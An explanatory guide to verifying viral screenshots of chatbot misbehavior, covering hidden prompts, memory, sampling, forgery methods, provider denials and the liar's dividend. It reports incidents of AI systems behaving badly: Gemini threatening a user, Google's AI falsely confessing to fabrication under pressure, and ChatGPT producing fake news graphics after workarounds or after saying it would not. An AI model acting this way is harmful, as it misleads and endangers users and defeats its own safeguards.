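# Verifying and weighing user-shared screenshots of chatbot misbehavior

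## What a chatbot screenshot shows and what it leaves out

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages with text from a language model, a system trained on large amounts of writing to predict how a text continues. Widely used chatbots include ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (from Google) and Claude (from Anthropic). When a chatbot gives a false, abusive or dangerous reply, the user often posts a screenshot of it, and much of the public evidence about chatbot misbehavior consists of these screenshots. A Gemini exchange about the restaurant chain KFC had passed 14.7 million views in November 2026 when Business Today reported, in *Google Gemini’s KFC conversation takes an awkward turn*, that nobody had independently verified it.

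Screenshots are weak records for two reasons. Anyone can edit an image, so a screenshot may be fabricated, showing a reply the system never produced. A genuine screenshot can also mislead, because it shows only a small part of what went into the reply. Any text the named system did produce is an authentic output, but it is also a steered output if instructions or earlier messages outside the image brought it about. A reader who sees only the image cannot tell whether the output was steered.

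### One exchange, from the system prompt to the reply

In an invented example, a novelist named Ines is writing a book about a quack doctor of the 1920s. She posts a screenshot of an exchange with a chatbot called Harrow because it amuses her. The screenshot shows her message, "Doctor, should I stop taking my heart pills?", and Harrow's reply, "Yes. Throw them in the river tonight and sleep soundly." A stranger reposts the image with the caption "Harrow tells heart patients to quit their medicine."

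Harrow's model received more than that question. The software around a model assembles one long text for it to continue, and the user's latest message is often the smallest part of it.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business running a product on the developer's model, places before the conversation. Harrow's includes the date and an instruction to be cautious on medical questions. Users seldom see this text. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation, partly to encourage certain behaviors, and that the company revises it from time to time. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It uses unpublished versions in other chats.

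Custom instructions come next. A user saves them once, and the chatbot then applies them to new conversations. Ines has saved: "You are Dr. Crane, who despises modern medicine. Never step out of character." In July 2023, when OpenAI introduced the feature, a developer known as swyx got ChatGPT to print the hidden wording around such instructions. Willison recorded in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* that the software put the user's profile into the model's input with a note that it would appear in every conversation. OpenAI may have changed that wording since. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others, and the larger limit is enough for a detailed character sheet.

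Memory is information that the chatbot keeps from a user's earlier conversations and supplies to the model in later ones. Harrow's memory holds the note that Ines is writing a novel and finds safety warnings tiresome. She never typed that as an instruction; it built up over weeks of chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* likewise distinguishes direct guidance that the user writes from information that develops across conversations. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may list sources below a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor behind the reply. Memory is on by default for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 25, 2026. An honest user can therefore post a steered output without knowing it was steered.

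Ines had also attached a draft chapter. Attachments enter the model's input along with the message, and material that the user never pasted in can enter it too. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* notes that ChatGPT can use information from a connected app as context in a conversation.

A screenshot may also leave out earlier messages in the same chat, which can matter a lot. Ines had spent half an hour asking Dr. Crane for shorter and crueler answers. Geo.tv's *All hail to Cockroaches!* (2026) recounts a real conversation in which Google's AI first summarized an Indian news story correctly. The reporters then asked for a link to a post on X and kept pressing when the AI made excuses. Eventually it said it had made up the whole story, even though the story was true, and a few messages later it took that back. A screenshot of the confession alone would make it look unprompted.

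Earlier messages can distort a reply even when the user isn't pressuring the chatbot. Schenk (2026), of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found that Gemini mixed up results when he used one chat to check several items for SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content. He advised starting a new chat for each item, and later added that the problem had been resolved.

| Part of the exchange | What it held in Ines's case | Does the posted image display it? |
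|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The date; a request for caution on medical questions | No |
| Custom instructions | "You are Dr. Crane"; never step out of character | No |
| Memory | She is writing a novel and dislikes warnings | No |
| Attachment | A draft chapter | No |
| Earlier messages | Half an hour of requests for crueler answers | No |
| Last message | The question about heart pills | Yes |
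| Reply | The advice to throw them in the river | Yes |

### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot's model does not hold one fixed answer to a given input. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), and the software picks one by chance. The software adds that token to the text, and the model works out new probabilities for the next one. This repeated selection by chance is called sampling. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back", and concludes that the same question may yield different answers.

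To use invented numbers, suppose that in an empty chat, with no custom instructions or memory, Harrow's model starts its answer to the question about heart pills with "No" 55 percent of the time, "Please" 30 percent, "I" 14 percent and "Yes" 1 percent. Most people who ask will then read some form of warning, though in different words, and about one in a hundred will get a reply that starts with "Yes". Even that reply may continue "Yes, but only if your doctor agrees", because the model samples each later word too. With Dr. Crane's hidden instructions in the input, the chance of "Yes" might rise to 60 percent, but sampling would still determine which reply appears.

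The model can also change while the name on the screen stays the same. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026 to alter its style and quality, without renaming it. Two people using the same product on the same day can also get different models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 7, 2026, the new version of ChatGPT runs on GPT-6 Sol for the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and on GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go, while the Pro reasoning option continues to use GPT-6 Astra. A screenshot captioned only "ChatGPT" doesn't show which of these models produced the text.

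### Regenerating a reply and editing a message

Chatbots let users take advantage of this variation by regenerating a reply, which means asking the chatbot to answer the same message again and possibly getting a different answer. According to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, Gemini users can do this only for the most recent response, and can switch between the versions with arrows below it. Ines regenerated twice because Harrow's first two answers ended with a line that spoiled the scene by stepping outside the story to tell her not to stop any medicine without seeing a doctor. Her screenshot doesn't show those two attempts, and the omission matters because a reply that took thirty tries is weaker evidence about a model than one that came on the first try.

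Message editing goes further, since the user rewrites an earlier message and the chatbot answers the new wording. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* says that Gemini regenerates the response after an edit, and Anthropic tells Claude's users that an edit creates a new branch of the conversation. The screen then shows a single continuous exchange, without the first wording or its answer. ChatGPT has a related feature, "Branch in new chat", that leaves the original conversation unchanged. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025) explains that it copies the history up to a chosen message into a new thread, which the user can take in another direction.

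Interfaces have sometimes shown a small counter, such as "1/2", beside a message that exists in more than one version, but a missing counter is weak evidence that no other version exists. In early 2026, users on OpenAI's community forum complained in *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)* that the arrows for switching between versions had vanished from their accounts. One of them found that the arrows still worked on a second account. Old versions still appeared in search results, but nobody could open them. In August 2026, a user who signs as Andy reported in *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour* that after an edit, the new version became the main conversation and he could no longer reach the old one. These are user reports, and several of the posters suspected a bug, but they show that what ChatGPT displays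 about discarded versions has varied by account and by month.

### Three claims in one caption

The caption on Ines's image, "Harrow tells heart patients to quit their medicine", asserts three things at once:

- Authenticity: Harrow produced this text.
- Ordinary use: it did so in the sort of conversation that the caption brings to mind, here a patient asking in earnest.
- Tendency: Harrow often gives such advice under those conditions.

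The authenticity claim is true, because Ines edited nothing, and Harrow's records would confirm that. The claim about ordinary use is false, because no patient was asking and a page of hidden instructions had told the model to play a quack. Suppose an investigator tests the claim about tendency by asking Harrow the question 1,000 times in new chats, without custom instructions or memory, and no reply advises stopping the pills. Harrow could still give that advice at a rate too low to show up in 1,000 tries, but the caption's "tells heart patients" is wrong.

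A tendency is always relative to stated conditions, though, and may differ under others. Suppose the investigator restores Dr. Crane's instructions and 400 of 1,000 replies now recommend the river without a warning. That is also a finding about Harrow, but not the one in the caption. Its makers may well want to act on it, because some people who play games of this kind with chatbots have heart disease. Conversely, someone could fake a screenshot of a failure that the model really does show every day.

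Of the three, ordinary use is the hardest to define, because there is no agreed standard for it. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published errors that it had drawn from Gemini models, Google objected that the testers had reached outdated models through "a developer channel that isn't representative of how most people use AI", but did not say that the replies were invented. Google also said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when its staff retested them. Full Fact explained that it could not tell which version people get in an app, so it had sampled three named models through the developer service. Full Fact's method identified the models but did not test the product that most people open. Google's retest used that product, but it took place later and Google itself reported the result.

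Timing causes similar trouble for the other claims. In June 2026 the news site Futurism reported at least 20 cases in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, treated monsters and objects from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project, as real. 24tv.ua's *AI Overviews потрапив у пастку фанатської фантастики* reports that Pranob Mehrotra of Digital Trends repeated such searches and could not confirm the findings. For one query no overview appeared, and Google's separate AI Mode labeled the creature as fictional. Google may have fixed the fault before Mehrotra searched. His result counts against the claim that the system was still making this error at that point, but it is very weak evidence about whether Futurism's examples were authentic.

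### Two errors and who pays for them

People can misjudge a screenshot by accepting a fake or by dismissing a real failure. A Google advertisement for the 2025 Super Bowl led to the first kind of error. It showed Gemini apparently writing a product description for a Wisconsin cheese shop, including the false claim that Gouda accounts for 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption. Fortune (2025) treated this as another case of AI making things up. But Android Central's *Google's incorrect Gemini response was actually faked entirely for Super Bowl ad*, crediting The Verge, pointed out that the same description had been on the shop's website as early as 2020, almost three years before Google released the chatbot. So Gemini did not invent the figure. It is less certain whether Gemini ever output the passage. A Google executive had defended the text as "grounded in the Web", and a system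 that reads the web can copy from it, but Android Central concluded that a human had written the lines and the advertisement had passed them off as Gemini's.

Google alone was to blame in that case. More often, a fake that people believe harms a company that did nothing wrong, engineers who search for a fault that does not exist, and readers who now hold a false belief about a tool they use. It also harms the next user with a genuine complaint, because people who remember being fooled are harder to convince.

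Dismissing a real failure does little harm to the person who dismisses it, but it hurts users who meet the same failure later. After Gemini sent a threatening message to a user named Reddy, Google called the message "non-sensical", and Reddy told CBS News that such words could push someone alone and considering self-harm "over the edge". Believing real reports can lead to fixes. According to CBS News, reporters had earlier found Google's AI recommending at least one small rock a day for vitamins and minerals, and Google then limited satirical sites in its health overviews and removed some of the results that had gone viral. Google would have had less reason to make these changes if everyone had thought the answers were forged.

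A blanket rule doesn't solve the problem, because someone who rejects every bare screenshot will accept few fakes but dismiss many real failures, and someone who believes them all will do the reverse. People can also wrongly call a real output fake when they discover that custom instructions lay behind it. Ines's image is authentic, even though its caption makes it misleading.

### The order of work

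The three claims suggest a sequence, in which each step uses what the one before it found:

1. Check whether the named system produced the text. A firm answer settles authenticity, and leaves the conditions of use open.
2. Look for a shared-conversation link, which is a web address on the provider's own site that displays a saved copy of a conversation or part of one, or for a stronger record. This can settle authenticity where the image cannot, and may supply some of the missing messages.
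3. Recover the instructions, memory and earlier messages outside the frame. They decide whether the use was of the kind that the caption implies.
4. Try to reproduce the output, many times and under written conditions. A close match supports authenticity and gives a first estimate of the tendency. A failure to match does not prove a forgery, because sampling varies and models change.
5. Decide how far the result should change a belief about the model, allowing for the way in which striking replies spread and dull ones do not. Only here can the claim about tendency get an answer.

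If the first step shows that the image is fabricated, it needs no further analysis. The model may still have the fault shown in the image, but determining whether it does requires other evidence.

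## Checking whether the chatbot produced the text

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and within days people were sharing screenshots of the worst answers. Some were genuine. Google did tell people to mix nontoxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, and to eat at least one rock a day. Others were forged, including one that seemed to show Google recommending jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) at first treated that answer as real. The newspaper corrected the article on May 24, citing a Google spokeswoman who said the result was fake and had never appeared.

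Nothing in the content showed that the bridge answer was forged. The glue recipe seems to have come from an old joke on Reddit, the answer about rocks came from the satirical newspaper The Onion, and the forged answer cited a Reddit user too. Readers would have believed the forgery if they had judged it by its resemblance to Google's known errors, and they would have dismissed the real answer about rocks if they had assumed that no search company would publish anything so absurd.

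At the end of the month Liz Reid, the head of Google's search business, published the company's account, which acknowledged that people had shared some real errors "along with a very large number of faked screenshots". She wrote that some fakes implied Google had given dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, but that "those AI Overviews never appeared". She admitted that the answers about glue and rocks were real and explained the one about rocks. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and one of the few websites that addressed the question belonged to a geological software company that had republished the satire. The AI Overview drew on that page.

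Some news outlets then reported a fake answer as real, while another overstated how many screenshots were fake. Quartz quoted Reid's denial about depression but, in the same article, listed the bridge answer as something AI Overviews had suggested. Tangermann, in *Google Admits Its AI Search Feature Is a Dumpster Fire*, also repeated it as real after Google's statement. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* changed "a very large number" of fakes to "most of the shared screenshots", which Google had not claimed. Four months later, in September, an X user was still warning others about a "doctored image" and linking to a fact-check of the depression answer, in a note preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024).

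### How people fabricate a reply, and what forensics can find

The most obvious way to fake a screenshot is to open a real one in an image editor and paste new words over the reply. Image forensics, the examination of picture files for traces of tampering, works best against this method. For example, saving a picture as a JPEG discards some fine detail. If someone pastes fresh text into a JPEG and saves it again, the old area has lost detail twice and the new text only once, and software can sometimes map the difference. Browsers also smooth the edges of letters with intermediate shades, in a pattern that depends on the font, the size and the device, so pasted words may have the wrong shading or sit a pixel too low. The file may also record which program last saved it.

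These traces don't survive well, because social networks commonly shrink and recompress pictures and strip out their metadata. Some methods designed for photographs detect breaks in the faint noise that a camera sensor leaves, but a screenshot has no such noise. Others detect patches copied from one part of a picture to another, but a chat window is mostly plain background, where all the patches look alike. Even a clear trace of editing needs interpretation, because an honest poster may have blacked out a name or circled the reply in red.

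Forensics is much less useful if the forger changes the text before taking the screenshot. Suppose Harrow, the invented chatbot, has answered "Please speak to your doctor before you stop any medicine." The forger opens the browser's developer tools, a panel that lets programmers inspect and alter a page, clicks on the reply and types "Yes. Throw them away." The browser displays the new text in Harrow's own font, color and spacing, and the forger takes an ordinary screenshot. The image is unedited and accurately records what was on the screen. The false words exist only in that browser's copy of the page, and reloading would bring back the original. The method requires no special skill and works on almost any web page, including posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

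An image generator can also draw the whole screen from scratch. In August 2026, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* described a test by CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, which asked four chatbots for fake news posts carrying eight false claims. ChatGPT produced most of them immediately and the rest after simple workarounds. In one run it drew an entire desktop with an open browser window and commented that this made the image look more like a real screenshot. In another it wrote that it could not help with such a graphic, then generated it anyway. Gemini's fakes were cruder, with the garbled lettering typical of generated images. Copilot added a small "AI-Generated" label, which a forger could presumably crop out.

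CORRECTIV asked for news graphics, not chat windows, and cautioned that other prompts or outlets might give different results. But a chat window is simpler to draw than a television channel's news page, so there is little reason to expect it to be harder to fake. The usual tools look for a seam between old and new areas, which a generated screen doesn't have. Detectors for generated images look for other signs, such as statistical regularities or a hidden watermark, but these too may weaken once someone has resized the picture or photographed it off a monitor. Mismatched lettering under a chatbot's reply is strong evidence of a fake, but a forensic examiner who finds nothing has learned very little, because two of the three methods of faking a screenshot may leave no trace.

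### The first post and its author

Inspecting the image often can't show whether the chatbot produced the text, so most of the work is finding out where the image came from. Investigators usually see a copy of a copy, with a caption that someone added along the way. A reverse image search may find earlier copies, and so may a search for an exact phrase from the reply, sorted by date. The earliest post is often less tightly cropped, and the person who posted it is the most likely to have the original conversation.

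In the invented case, this search would lead from the stranger's caption back to Ines, whose own post might well mention the novel. The investigator would still not know whether Harrow wrote the words, but could ask Ines and would have good reason to distrust the caption.

An account's other posts can suggest a motive for faking a screenshot. An account that publishes comic dialogues every day, or sells a rival product, calls for more caution than one that has never mentioned AI before. The New York Times reported that during the AI Overviews affair, people competed to post the most outlandish answers, and some doctored the results. But a motive to entertain doesn't make an image false, since many people also shared the genuine glue recipe for laughs.

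The investigator should save everything before contacting anyone, because a poster who is asked an awkward question may delete the post. The saved copy should include the image at the largest size available, the post's address, date, time and full text, and any replies in which the poster explains how the exchange came about. An independent web archive is better than a folder on the investigator's own computer because other people can check it. According to the note's page in the Birdwatch Archive, embedding the original post is no longer reliable, so without a saved copy, a later reader may see the note but not the picture that prompted it.

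### Comparing the screen with the real product

Chatbot companies often redesign their products, so a screenshot is best compared with the same product on the same kind of device in the month when the poster claims to have used it. Dated reviews, help pages and other users' screenshots can serve as references. The details to compare are the icons, button labels, position of the user's message, link style and any standing notice about errors.

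The Quint, an Indian news site with a fact-checking desk, examined a photograph of Saurav Das, a leader of the Cockroach Janta Party, at a press conference. People online claimed that his phone showed ChatGPT and that the chatbot had prepared his talking points. The fact-checkers noted that the phone looked like an iPhone 17 Pro or Pro Max, took a screenshot of ChatGPT on an iPhone, and found that the icons did not match those in the photograph. Gemini, Perplexity, Grok and Claude did not match either. The fact-checkers then opened a note in Apple's Notes app, and its layout resembled the one in the photograph.

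The last step made the case much stronger. A mismatch alone might have had an innocent cause, such as an older version of the app, another language setting, or a new design the company was testing on some users. A different app that fitted the picture was a better explanation than any of those. When everything matches, the comparison proves less, because a forger who edits a live page keeps the correct layout.

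The wording can also be checked, and it can point to an authentic output as well as to a fake. Someone traced the glue recipe's advice to a 2013 Reddit thread about cheese sliding off pizza. Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes* calls the resemblance uncanny, down to the amount of glue and the word "tackiness". A similar check was possible for an answer that repeated a satirical article about presidents at the University of Wisconsin–Madison as fact. The AI Overview no longer appeared when the reporter searched, but an older Google feature that displays extracts from web pages still presented the same satire as an answer. Finding such a source makes it more believable that the system wrote the text, but doesn't prove it, since a forger could have used the same source.

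A fake notice about Claude shows both the use and the danger of judging by wording. In early 2026, a viral post on X claimed that Anthropic had banned a user and shown them a message saying they had been "banned and reported to authorities". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude “Banned and reported to authorities” message isn’t real* reported that Anthropic denied it. Such a notice would come from the company's account software, not the language model, so nobody could test it by chatting with Claude. But outsiders could compare it with what Anthropic tells people it does ban. They can appeal through a form, which they must log in with the banned account to reach, and users of its Free, Pro and Max plans can still log in to export their data. A notice telling a user on one of those plans that all access had ended for good would conflict with this.

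Genuine notices can also be vague. In April 2026, Pato Molina, the chief technology officer of the Argentine financial firm Belo, complained that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of the firm's Claude accounts. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic cited policy violations without specifying which terms the firm had broken. It later restored access after the suspension turned out to be a false positive. Someone who had seen the fake notice and come to doubt reports of sudden bans might have dismissed Molina's complaint.

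Anthropic does sometimes report users to the police, so rejecting the notice on the assumption that it never does would also have been a mistake. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from later in the year. In August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company banned the account and notified the San Francisco police. The man said he had been joking. About six weeks later, deputies in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic passed on messages in which she threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office. An image can therefore be forged even if the kind of event it shows does happen.

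### Asking the poster for the whole conversation

A person who really had the conversation can usually produce more of it than one screenshot. The request should be polite and should not suggest an answer, because the poster may be an honest user who is upset by what the chatbot wrote. It should also come early, before the poster clears the chat history. An investigator would ask for:

- the original image file, before any cropping or reposting
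- the date, the time and the time zone
- the product, the plan, and the model if the screen named one
- every message from the first to the last, with any attachments
- any custom instructions and the contents of memory
- the number of times that the poster regenerated the reply or edited a message
- a shared-conversation link

If the product offers no link, a screen recording is the next best evidence. The poster starts recording, reloads the page, opens the chat from the history list and scrolls slowly from top to bottom. Reloading removes simple edits made in the browser. A determined forger can still write a small script that changes the words again each time the page loads, but that takes much more effort than most people would put into a joke. A video call in which the investigator chooses what the poster clicks on makes forgery harder still.

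The answers may also reveal inconsistencies. A poster might claim to have used a model that the company had not yet released, or send a longer screenshot in which the reply differs by a few words from the one in the post. Such a contradiction is strong evidence against the image. A refusal is weaker evidence because people tell chatbots about private matters such as illness and marriage, and someone willing to share one shocking reply may have good reason to withhold the rest of the chat. It helps to offer the poster alternatives, such as showing the chat on a call without handing over a copy. If the poster declines every option, the image remains unverified.

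### Why asking the chatbot is no test

Many people skip these checks and paste the screenshot into the chatbot to ask whether it is real. Business Today tried something similar with a Gemini exchange that an X user named Lakshya had posted as screenshots. In them, he kept asking why KFC has that name, although Gemini had already explained that the letters stand for Kentucky Fried Chicken. The replies grew shorter and more dramatic. Gemini appeared to joke about shutting down its servers and then, after Lakshya mentioned ChatGPT, to make a remark about finding him.

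Reporters at Business Today asked Gemini whether it could make a threatening remark by accident, get carried away in a conversation, or talk like that if a user wanted an unfiltered friend. Gemini repeatedly said it would not, because its guardrails prevent threats of physical harm even as a joke. When they asked about the viral images, it called them a staged meme and pointed to the creator's watermark, the scripted punchlines and the lack of verification. The reporters rightly did not treat these answers as proof that the screenshots were fake.

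Gemini had no way to know, because a chatbot cannot normally look up what it wrote to someone else, and nothing in Business Today's account suggests that Gemini consulted any record of Lakshya's chat. Its model composed an answer as it would to any other question, and writing about a chatbot's safety rules tends to describe what the rules are for, not how the system behaves after twenty provocations. Gemini's message to Reddy, which Google did not disown, had already shown that the guardrails do not rule out threats, whether or not the KFC chat was real.

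Gemini's reasons are weak, and anyone looking at the pictures could have given them. A watermark shows that somebody wanted credit for the post. A comedian may have written the neat punchlines, or a model may have produced them after picking up the tone of a teasing conversation. Gemini also cited the lack of verification, but that was the question Business Today had started with.

A chatbot's confession would be no better evidence than its denial, since Geo.tv's reporters drew a false confession from Google's AI. AI tools are also unreliable judges of whether other material is authentic. Full Fact searched for stills from misleading videos it had already checked, and the AI summary failed to recognize the problem for at least ten of the clips (*Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, 2025). Putting Lakshya's questions to Gemini many times in the same order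 would have been a more useful experiment, because it tests what the system does instead of what it writes about itself.

### What a company's denial is worth

The provider is far better placed than its chatbot to check whether the chatbot produced the text. It may have records of the conversations, which staff can search if they know the account and the approximate time. It can also check whether its software has ever contained a given notice. Outsiders can do neither, so the Times was right to take Google's denial seriously.

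The company that runs the chatbot has an interest in whether people believe the screenshot. Willison's *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search* repeats hearsay that providers talk internally of "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose biggest risk is that someone will take an embarrassing picture. A company that thinks this way would benefit if the public doubted such screenshots. It might also wrongly deny in good faith that its chatbot produced the text, because the user has deleted the chat or an employee searched the wrong dates.

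How much weight a company's denial deserves depends on how often the company denies authentic outputs. In an invented sample of 100 viral screenshots of one chatbot, 50 are fake and 50 show authentic outputs. The company denies 45 of the fakes. If it also denies five of the authentic ones, 45 of its 50 denials are correct, or 90 percent. If it denies 25 of the authentic ones, 45 of its 70 denials are correct, or about 64 percent. Outsiders seldom know how often a company denies authentic outputs, but they can check whether it has admitted embarrassing ones before and exactly what it is denying now.

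| What the provider states | Example | How to weigh it |
|---|---|---|
| The output never appeared | Google on depression, smoking in pregnancy and dogs in cars | Strong if the company explains what records it searched; otherwise a specific claim from an interested party |
| We could not reproduce it | Part of Google's first response to the AI Overviews screenshots | Weak, because sampling varies and the company may already have fixed the fault |
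| Yes, our system produced it | Google on glue and rocks | Very strong, since the admission hurts the company |
| No comment | Google on the KFC exchange | Almost no weight either way |

In Google's first response to reports of outlandish AI-generated search summaries in 2024, spokeswoman Lara Levin told The New York Times that the company had seen examples "that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". Only the first of these is an allegation of forgery. *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that the Associated Press asked Google twice within about a week which wild mushrooms to eat and got different answers. An expert found problems in both. The change in the answer is no reason to think that the Associated Press forged the first one.

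Reid's later statement was better because she named subjects and flatly denied that the answers had ever appeared, but she did not explain how Google knew. Google says it handles billions of searches a day. To show that an answer never appeared, it would need either a complete record of past answers or a technical reason why the system could not have given it, and Reid mentioned neither. She encouraged readers who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves, but in the same statement she listed more than a dozen technical changes, including new restrictions on health questions, so a harmless result would no longer show that a screenshot was fake.

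Google also reported finding violations of its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries that displayed an AI Overview. Even if that figure is right, it can't show that a particular screenshot is fake. At just under that rate, 70 million such queries would produce almost ten violations, and people would be most eager to screenshot those answers.

On balance, Google's denial about the bridge answer deserves belief. It was specific, and one person with a verifiable record could have shown it was false. Google also admitted to other humiliating answers in the same statement, but that is limited evidence of honesty, because Proof News had collected and verified about two dozen bad responses that month and a blanket denial would have failed. The Times's correction, however, relies on the spokeswoman's word and mentions no independent check, so the accurate wording was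 "Google says this is a fake."

### The liar's dividend

Well-known fakes make later denials easier to believe. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone can get by calling true evidence fake. An essay from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, summarizes their reasoning that false claims of forgery become more persuasive as people learn how realistic forgeries have become.

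In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea on politicians. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of real scandals involving four politicians, either from a written report or, in two of the experiments, from video. Some then read an invented rebuttal in which the politician called the story fake news or a deepfake, a realistic forgery made with AI. One version played on how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents to rally the politician's supporters.

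When a written report exposed a politician, both versions raised support for the politician across party lines. They worked better than silence or an apology, and at least as well as a denial that did not allege fakery. They mostly failed against video, although one experiment found some effect for the version that attacked opponents. The false claims did not generally lower trust in the media. Their effect on belief in the scandal was mixed and depended on how the researchers measured belief.

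That last result limits what we can learn from the experiments about chatbot screenshots. The main finding is about support for a politician, and voters may support someone they still think is guilty. With a screenshot, the question is whether to believe that the chatbot wrote the words, and the experiments' evidence on belief is unclear. Companies also have no equivalent of party loyalty, though some products have devoted fans. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, extend their conclusion to "other public figures", but the scandals they used involved politicians.

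Companies do sometimes argue that evidence against them may be fake. According to the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*, Tesla's lawyers opposed the use in court of Elon Musk's past statements about the safety of self-driving cars by alleging that they might be deepfakes. A screenshot falls somewhere between the written reports and the videos in the experiments, because it is a picture of text, and most people know how easily text can be changed. I can't justify a precise estimate, but a false denial seems more likely to work against a bare screenshot than against a continuous recording of the same chat.

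In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain. An investigator who has confirmed an output should therefore publish the supporting record beside the company's denial, so that readers don't have to choose between two unsupported assertions. An investigator who agrees with the company that a screenshot is fake should likewise cite the evidence, such as a mismatched layout, a contradiction in the poster's story or a search of the provider's records, so that others can test it.

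## What a shared link proves, and which records prove more

A shared-conversation link is the easiest supporting record for a poster to supply. When Ines clicks "Share", the company behind Harrow saves a copy of her conversation on its server and gives her a web address for it. A stranger who opens the address receives the text directly from the company. Ines can change the words in her own browser, as the forger did with the developer tools, but she can't change what the server sends to the stranger.

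A shared link works as evidence only if readers open it themselves and check where it leads. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* advises confirming that a link is on ChatGPT's own domain. This is worth doing because anyone can build a look-alike site and fill it with invented replies. Readers can't make this check from a screenshot of a shared page.

### How the links differ

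ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok all offer public links, but the links include different things. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's page, Google's Gemini help page, Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* and *Share and unshare chats*, and answers that xAI (2025) published for Grok users. In the Gemini column, a Gem is a version of Gemini that someone has set up with standing instructions.

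| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the link covers | The chat up to the moment of sharing, or one reply | The whole chat, or one prompt and its reply | The chat up to the moment of sharing | A conversation; no further detail |
| Can its content change later? | Yes, if the creator updates it | No | Yes, if the creator updates it | Not stated |
| When it stops working | The creator deletes the link, the chat or the account | The creator deletes the link or any part of the chat; otherwise after six months by default | The creator turns off sharing | The creator removes the link |
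| Standing instructions | Hidden | A Gem's name appears; its instructions appear only if the creator agrees | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attachments | Supported images and files may appear | Uploaded images appear | Files stay hidden, as does raw data from connected tools | Not stated |

None of the four companies promises that a link will show the chatbot's memory of the user, the model's name or the replies the user discarded by regenerating, so an investigator has to ask the poster for these separately.

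Work accounts have tighter sharing rules. Only members of the same workspace can open a link from ChatGPT's business and education plans, and Claude's Team and Enterprise plans don't allow public links at all. Google (2026) lets administrators allow employees to share Gemini chats publicly, but the setting is off by default. An employee who honestly reports that a chatbot misbehaved at work may therefore be unable to give an outsider a working link.

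If a user can update a shared link, it may stop showing what earlier readers saw. Suppose Harrow's links work like ChatGPT's and Claude's. On Monday, Ines's link shows the advice to throw the pills in the river. On Tuesday, she regenerates the reply, gets a sensible warning and updates the link. Anyone who opens it on Wednesday will see the warning and may conclude that Monday's readers made the story up. Gemini's links can't be updated, but they expire, and they disappear early if the user deletes the chat from their history. A dead link is therefore poor evidence of a fake, and the investigator should archive the page on the day it first appears.

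The title of a shared chat also deserves little trust. OpenAI's *How to Update a Shared Link*, a help page that OpenAI has since replaced, said that a link's creator could change the conversation's title, usually without changing the link's address. A title such as "Heart patient asks for help" may therefore be the poster's own description. A link also doesn't normally show who had the conversation, because ChatGPT's links are anonymous by default and Google doesn't add the user's name to Gemini's.

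### What a link to one reply removes

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, how much of a chat a link shows depends on which button the user pressed. The share button at the top of the chat shares everything up to that point, while the one on an individual reply shares only that reply.

If Harrow had this second option, Ines could publish a link to only the reply, "Yes. Throw them in the river tonight and sleep soundly." The link would leave out the half hour in which she asked for crueler answers, and possibly her last question too, since OpenAI doesn't specify whether the question stays. It would prove that Harrow wrote the reply, but it could show less of the conversation than her screenshot, which included her question. Gemini's narrower option keeps the prompt with the reply but drops everything before them.

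A shared page that shows a single exchange may contain the whole conversation or only the end of a long one. It is best to ask the poster for a new link made with the button at the top of the chat.

### Whether viewers learn about the poster's settings

Even a link to a whole ChatGPT conversation leaves out the user's custom instructions, according to OpenAI. This is sensible for privacy, since many users describe their job or health in them, but a link to Ines's full conversation would therefore omit the instruction to play Dr. Crane.

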